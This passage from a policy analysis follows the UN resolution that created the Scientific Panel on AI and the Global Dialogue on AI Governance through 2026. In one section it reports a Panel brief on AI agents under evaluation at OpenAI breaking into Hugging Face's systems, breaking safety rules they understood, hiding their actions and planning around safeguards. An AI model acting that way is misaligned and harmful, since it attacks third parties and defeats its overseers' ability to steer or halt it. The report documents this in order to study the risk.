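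The United States could easily have made the same complaint about two new AI bodies, but it let the resolution pass. The press summary includes no American remarks on it. Washington may have supported the text or thought it too weak to be worth opposing. Its later conduct fits the second explanation better. In February 2026, it requested a recorded vote on the appointment of the Panel's members, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

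Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77, said the Group was "pleased to join consensus". It thanked Kenya for representing the Group in the eight months of talks, and said the Group had shown considerable flexibility and offered bridging proposals at every stage. It added that nobody should mistake this flexibility for a willingness to compromise on the Group's core priorities, which it listed as capacity-building, a meaningful part in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity of both bodies under a strong intergovernmental framework.

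The resolution does not fully meet any of the Group's four points. The paragraph on capacity-building provides no funding, states' nominations need only be considered, the form of the Dialogue's outcome is undefined, and continuity is left to the review. The Group was probably signalling in its statement that it will raise these points again, most likely in 2027.

Denmark, speaking for the European Union, told the Assembly that consensus sent "a strong signal" of the UN's relevance to fast-moving technology. It also said that the two bodies would build capacity by sharing knowledge and pooling experience, which would especially benefit developing countries. This kind of capacity-building would cost much less than the G77's version, which includes access to high-performance computing. In their speeches, the two blocs used the same term for different things, which helps explain how both could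 welcome the same paragraph.

Other governments' views are harder to date. Rahimi-Midani, writing on 11 September, quotes Iran as insisting that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and adds that others quietly shared this view. He also reports that the United States asked for meaningful participation by women and girls, and that China drew attention to its own plans. China's statement refers to its World AI Conference in July, where it launched a global action plan on AI governance and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. The statement must therefore come from the last weeks of the process, quite possibly from the adoption meeting. Rahimi-Midani leaves open whether the Chinese organisation would compete with the UN bodies or complement them.

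### Who got what

The table sets the main demands from the negotiation against the adopted text.

| Demand | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A plenary of governments above the Panel and a bureau elected by states | G77 | Up to two briefings of the Assembly a year; the Panel elects its own chairs |
| A part for states in nominations | G77 | "Due consideration" for their nominees |
| Quarterly digests and commissioned studies | G77 | One report a year, on existing research |
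| Separate tracks in the Dialogue for governments and others | G77 | A shared plenary with a segment for governments |
| A Dialogue not attached to other meetings | G77 | Attached to existing UN meetings |
| Fellowships and training on the IPCC's model | G77 | Voluntary travel support; UN agencies encouraged to give tailored assistance |
| No policy recommendations from the Panel | Nordic countries | A "non-prescriptive" report |
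| No negotiated outcome from the Dialogue | Nordic countries, ICC | Consultations on "common understandings" |
| People from industry on the Panel | ICC, CCIA | Eligible, but without reserved seats |
| Disclosure of interests before and after appointment | Civil-society groups | Mandatory |
| Mandates based partly on international humanitarian law | Civil-society groups | No mention; military AI excluded |

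The European countries got most of what they wanted on the structure of the two bodies. Scientists write the report, governments cannot edit it, and the Dialogue is open to outsiders. The G77 did not get the plenary, elected bureau or separate tracks it wanted, but it did better on who takes part and what they discuss. The nationality limit and the rule on co-chairs guarantee a wide spread of countries on the Panel, and any government can attend the Dialogue. This is a considerable gain for the countries that earlier AI initiatives had left out.

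Business groups got nearly everything they wanted. The main exception was that they failed to keep governments from negotiating over wording, and paragraph 8 is a mild version of what they feared. Civil-society groups won the disclosure rule and a separate place for human rights on the Dialogue's agenda, but did not get what they wanted on military AI.

### Independence, funding and participation

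The first commentators praised states for reaching an agreement more than they praised its contents. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, called it a "timely and substantive step" at a time when consensus is rare, and thought that both bodies stood out for their ambition and design. Spain's Foreign Ministry, in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), took the consensus as a sign of broad support. States agreed on who will study AI and where they will discuss it, but on almost nothing about how to govern it. Rahimi-Midani therefore overstated the result by writing that all 193 states had reached consensus on how to govern AI.

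Rahimi-Midani's main worry about independence is that the Panel could lose credibility before its first report if the selection looks political. The design gives some protection, because a state would have to persuade the Secretary-General to get a friendly expert onto the Panel and win over the Assembly to remove someone. But the Secretary-General depends on member states for the UN's budget and may avoid candidates that a large contributor would oppose. Outsiders could detect this most easily by comparing the final list with the published criteria and the full pool of applicants, but the resolution requires only the criteria to be published.

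Rahimi-Midani also fears that "gender balance" could become a formality, with women on the Panel but without influence over its work. The resolution goes a little beyond counting women, because it requires members to consider gender balance when they elect their chairs and vice-chairs, but it sets no quota for either.

The criticism about money is harder to answer. Rahimi-Midani points out that the resolution acknowledges wide gaps in capacity but makes no firm commitment on financing, training or the transfer of knowledge. The UN's AI Advisory Body had proposed a global fund for AI alongside the Panel and the Dialogue, but the resolution does not create one. In the co-facilitators' defence, their mandate was to settle the terms of reference for the Panel and the Dialogue, and no donors had come forward for a fund. The Panel may still help indirectly by documenting what each country lacks,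 although governments without computing power already know that they lack it.

Governments gave outside groups little time during the negotiations, and Rahimi-Midani warns that the Dialogue could turn into an "intergovernmental echo chamber" if this continues. The resolution is more open than the talks that produced it, since it provides for an annual multi-stakeholder plenary and for outside contributions to the consultations in paragraph 8. How open the Dialogue is in practice depends heavily on matters the resolution does not regulate, such as accreditation, speaking time and whether a small organisation from Nairobi or La Paz can afford the trip to Geneva.

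## What the resolution has produced, September 2025 to December 2026

### The launch and the search for 40 experts

The UN launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, a month after the Assembly adopted the resolution. Annalena Baerbock of Germany had succeeded Yang as President of the Assembly. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Baerbock (2025) greeted the Prime Minister of Spain and the Foreign Minister of Costa Rica before the Secretary-General, so both co-facilitators' governments had sent someone much more senior than their ambassadors.

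The meeting was largely ceremonial. Governments, UN agencies and others said what they expected from the first full Dialogue in 2026, according to IISD (2025), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The Group of 77 asked for "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes", although the only outcome the resolution provided for in 2026 was a summary by the co-chairs.

Secretary-General António Guterres opened the call for Panel members on the same day and closed it on 31 October. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the Panel's *FAQ*. The news agency AP reported that Guterres said the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies had reviewed the candidates.

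The co-facilitators had struck these three names from the paragraph on the secretariat. The digital office now coordinates the Panel's secretariat anyway, with staff from the other two. In the final text, the General Assembly asks the Secretary-General only to draw on the whole UN system. He was therefore free to choose this arrangement, and the deletion changed very little in practice.

On 4 February 2026 Guterres proposed 19 women and 21 men for the panel. They come from 33 countries, well above the minimum of 20 required by the limit of two members per nationality. The two from the United States are Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. The two from China are Song Haitao and Wang Jian.

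The limit works less well for companies, because the resolution allows no more than two members from one employer but does not cap the industry's total share. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large US technology firm. Both Americans on the Panel are academics, so all four must be there as citizens of other countries. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* identifies two members from such firms: Joelle Barral, a French research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian scientist at Microsoft.

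### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly often makes appointments without a vote. At the start of its meeting on 12 February, it appointed two members of a UN oversight unit this way, one of them an American. The United States then asked for a recorded vote on the Panel. The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations summary. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. AP also quotes her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that Washington would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

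The argument about dictating is weak, because neither body can dictate anything. The United States also had not asked for a vote in August 2025, when the Assembly created both bodies. Lovelace's complaint about the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the experts was stronger. The resolution requires the Secretary-General to publish the selection criteria, but not to explain why these 40 people were chosen ahead of more than 2,500 others.

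Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, a Russian expert on AI regulation. Its delegate said that Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Ukraine could not vote against him alone, because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together. In Rev 3, the co-facilitators had removed the word "closed" from the description of the list, but the Assembly still treated the list as closed. The press summary records no Russian reply.

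Other delegations responded more to the United States than to Ukraine. The Group of 77, now speaking through Uruguay, regretted the vote and credited Guterres with seeking broad geographical representation. Mexico praised the balance of the list. The European Union called on the members to uphold the Panel's independence, and the United Kingdom urged them to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" in the Panel's work.

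Support was broad but not especially active. The G77 and the EU together have about 160 members, so more than 40 of them must have missed the vote. Absences are common in the Assembly and do not necessarily mean opposition.

After the vote, Spain's representative spoke on behalf of both co-facilitators. He welcomed the fact that the words of the resolution had "come to life" and said AI requires "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". He also offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting.

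### From March to the June briefing

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs, in line with the resolution's pairing rule. Bengio is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018 and helps run LawZero, an AI safety organisation. Ressa is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. According to UN News' *‘The world is looking to you for clarity’* (2026), Guterres told the members they did not have to "start from zero", since the UN's earlier advisory body had done some of the work.

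The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepted Spain's offer and met in Madrid in April, as a photograph on its home page confirms. Its members then had less than three months to finish a report. Bengio later called the meeting crucial, and he described its results when he and Ressa briefed the Assembly on 19 June, according to the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript.

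The members had divided themselves into seven working groups by ranking the topics they knew best. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no additional say in its decisions. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. In Madrid they added a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. Most members had two or three meetings a week, which was a heavy load alongside their other jobs.

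The resolution gave the panel's scientists hardly any procedure. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text out of expediency. At the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of governments sets the rules. The vague text gave the scientists more freedom, but they had to invent their working methods while writing the report.

Ressa acknowledged to the Assembly that forty scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". ARTICLE 19 had warned of this in April 2025. Ressa thought the concerns all members shared were still alarming enough to be useful. That is a reasonable defence, but readers of a consensus text cannot see how much further some members would have gone.

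The blocs' questions on 19 June resembled their positions of a year earlier. The G77 asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", although the resolution requires reports to be non-prescriptive. The Arab Group, represented by Saudi Arabia, insisted that member states have a crucial role in any future arrangements. The EU asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest, how it would reflect scientific disagreements and how it could respond between annual reports. It also suggested nine topics for thematic briefs, including cybersecurity, labour markets and the effects of AI on children.

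Bengio used the occasion to ask governments to fund more meetings like the one in Madrid. The resolution's phrase "within existing resources" had already caused scepticism. At a press conference earlier in the year, a South African reporter reminded Guterres that the UN expected to run out of cash in July, the month of the first Dialogue, and asked how it would support the Panel. According to the UN transcript, Guterres replied that he had no doubt that funds would be found for a purpose of global interest. He was right, at least for the first report, which Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private American foundation, helped pay for.

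### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. It released the executive summary in all six official UN languages and the full text in English and French. Bengio had told the Assembly that the report could not be exhaustive and that the first annual report would follow in 2027. On the report's web page, however, the Panel calls the 2027 document its "next" annual report, which would make this one the first. Either way, the resolution called for a report at each Dialogue, and the Panel delivered one less than five months after its appointment.

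Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The Panel also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence in order to act but may find that it is too late by the time the evidence is clear. The findings follow the seven working groups:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
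- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

In the press release, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). His statement concerns the limits of knowledge, which fits a mandate to assess risks. In the same release, Guterres urged leaders to act "without delay". The ban on policy advice applies to the Panel, not to him, so he can call for action while the Panel assesses the risks.

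The most detailed criticism came a week later from researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the Panel presented a smooth consensus, with only a note that "no member endorses every point". They say it is unclear why the report covers frontier AI and catastrophic risk at such length but the harms of existing systems more thinly, and they point out that this emphasis matches the research of some of the Panel's best-known members.

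Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the Panel warns against safety assessments by AI developers, yet relies on developers' own figures for many claims about capabilities. Part of this problem comes from the resolution, which only allows the Panel to synthesise existing research. Companies produce or pay for much of the research on the most advanced models. The Panel could still have marked which findings rested on companies' own tests, and it could do so in 2027 without a change to its mandate.

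They were also unsure whether governments might filter the Panel's findings, as happens with the IPCC's summary for policymakers. The resolution does not give governments that power, and the Panel's FAQ rules out any UN review or approval of the findings.

### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, just before the AI for Good summit. Its co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. According to *Setting the Scene*, the UN's transcript of the opening, Tammsaar welcomed nearly 4,000 participants, and the organisers had received about 1,600 written contributions. The organisers had grouped the resolution's seven subjects into four clusters to fit them into two days.

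López told the delegates that countries need more than attendance to participate effectively, including skills, infrastructure and financing. Tammsaar said the objective was to understand differences better and find areas of agreement, not to eliminate the differences. This modest aim suited the resolution but fell short of what the G77 had requested at the launch.

The most concrete proposals at the opening came from Guterres, who set out four priorities:

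- On safety, he wanted common standards for testing the most advanced systems. He also called for a pledge on child safety, under which companies would test systems that children can reach, block sexual images of children and connect children in distress to human help.
- On human rights, he wanted people and not machines to make high-stakes decisions in courts, hospitals and policing.
- On capacity, he said that more than 20 states had nominated centres for a network to share skills, and promised to send the Assembly recommendations for a global fund for AI.
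- On transparency, he asked AI companies to disclose their use of carbon, water and land.

Governments had not negotiated any of these, and the resolution gives the Dialogue no means of adopting them. Guterres also used the platform to call for a ban on "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without human control. He acknowledged that the Dialogue covers only civilian AI but said that AI "does not respect that line". The co-facilitators had twice widened the military exclusion, which restricts the work of the two bodies but evidently does not prevent speakers from raising military AI.

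Countries still disagreed over whether the UN should be discussing AI at all. One had called the Dialogue an overreach five months before Guterres told the hall that 193 nations were stepping through the door together. The other differences had been clear in June, when developing countries wanted financing and access to technology, while the EU put more emphasis on the Panel's integrity and human rights.

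### The brief on the OpenAI incident

The resolution did not make clear whether the Panel could publish thematic briefs between annual reports or only as parts of them. The Panel settled this in practice on 21 September 2026, when it released its first brief as a separate document. The brief covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No state seems to have challenged the Panel's right to publish briefs separately, and the EU had already encouraged it to do so in June.

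In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system. By the Panel's definition, people have lost control of an autonomous system when they can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt it.

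The Panel drew two lessons. The simpler one is that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. The more serious one is that today's training can produce agents with their own goals, which break safety rules they understand and hide what they do. If so, better security would not be enough, because an agent that understands a safeguard can plan around it. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will remain controllable.

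Two months from incident to assessment is very fast by UN standards, and the IPCC's procedures would hardly have allowed it. Working this fast meant that the Panel issued the brief in an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The Panel also came close to exceeding its mandate when it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. It did not tell governments how to respond, although its members pointed to aviation and medicine, where incident reporting and independent scrutiny are routine.

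### The conflict-of-interest allegations

Four days after the brief, the British news site Byline Times published an investigation into the Panel's funding ties. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

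At least one such tie is easy to verify. The Omidyar Network Fund, one of the Panel's four named donors, belongs to the Omidyar Network, which announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic. The Guardian, which has also received the network's money, disclosed this in a note quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. There is no evidence that the Omidyar Network influenced the Panel's work, though a shareholder in Anthropic might welcome a harsh brief about its main rival, OpenAI. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism by Tucker and colleagues, also receives grants from the network.

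Whether any of this breaks the resolution is a separate matter. Paragraph 2 obliges individuals to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, so the answer depends on the kind of tie:

- A member who works for an AI company must disclose the job, but may keep it and serve.
- A member whose institute takes grants from an investor in an AI company probably has to disclose that too. The Panel's FAQ extends the duty to all interests that "could create a conflict". But the co-facilitators dropped the phrase about potential and perceived conflicts in Rev 3, so a member could argue that such an indirect tie falls outside the rule.
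- A donor to the Panel has no duty under paragraph 2. A different clause requires voluntary contributions to be public, and the Panel did name its donors, though without amounts or conditions.

The UN could therefore acknowledge conflicts of interest without admitting a breach, because a member breaches the rule only by hiding an interest. Outsiders have no way to find out whether a member has done so, and Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of members' interests in the July report. The rule gives the Panel little protection against accusations, because even members who disclosed everything cannot easily prove it.

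In its FAQ, the Panel gives the general answer that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help to keep its advice impartial. Ressa had addressed the subject more openly in June, when she told the Assembly that the members had felt the pull of governments and of a field that industry heavily funds, and that they had "held the line". She was probably sincere, but she was offering an assurance of good faith, and the EU had asked for mechanisms.

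According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the Panel's declarations be published in full, that a committee be able to exclude members from work on particular topics, and that funding be pooled so that no donor can be linked to a particular report. The Panel could publish its members' declarations without going back to the General Assembly, but pooled funding would need the cooperation of the donors and the UN secretariat.

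### Preparations for 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside the UN forum on science, technology and innovation. The Panel will present its annual report there, about ten months after its preliminary report. Bengio told the Assembly in June that the Panel would publish more briefs before then and might set up a way to consult outside experts and organisations. The members' terms run until 11 February 2029, so the same 40 people can write the 2027 and 2028 reports.

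The FAQ describes the second Dialogue as coinciding with the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, but the Assembly session that will conduct the review does not open until September 2027. The gap is useful because the second Dialogue's co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" and pass the result to the review.

Guterres has sought funding that the resolution did not provide. On 23 November 2026, at a press conference with Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, he said that the proposed global fund would aim for $3 billion to help developing countries build AI capacity. That is less than 1% of private investment in AI infrastructure in 2025, which, he said in Geneva, was nearly half a trillion dollars. He also described the fund as a proposal of the General Assembly. *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), a fact-check by Verum Signal, rated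 that claim unsupported because Guterres himself had proposed the fund to the Assembly. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to pay for it.
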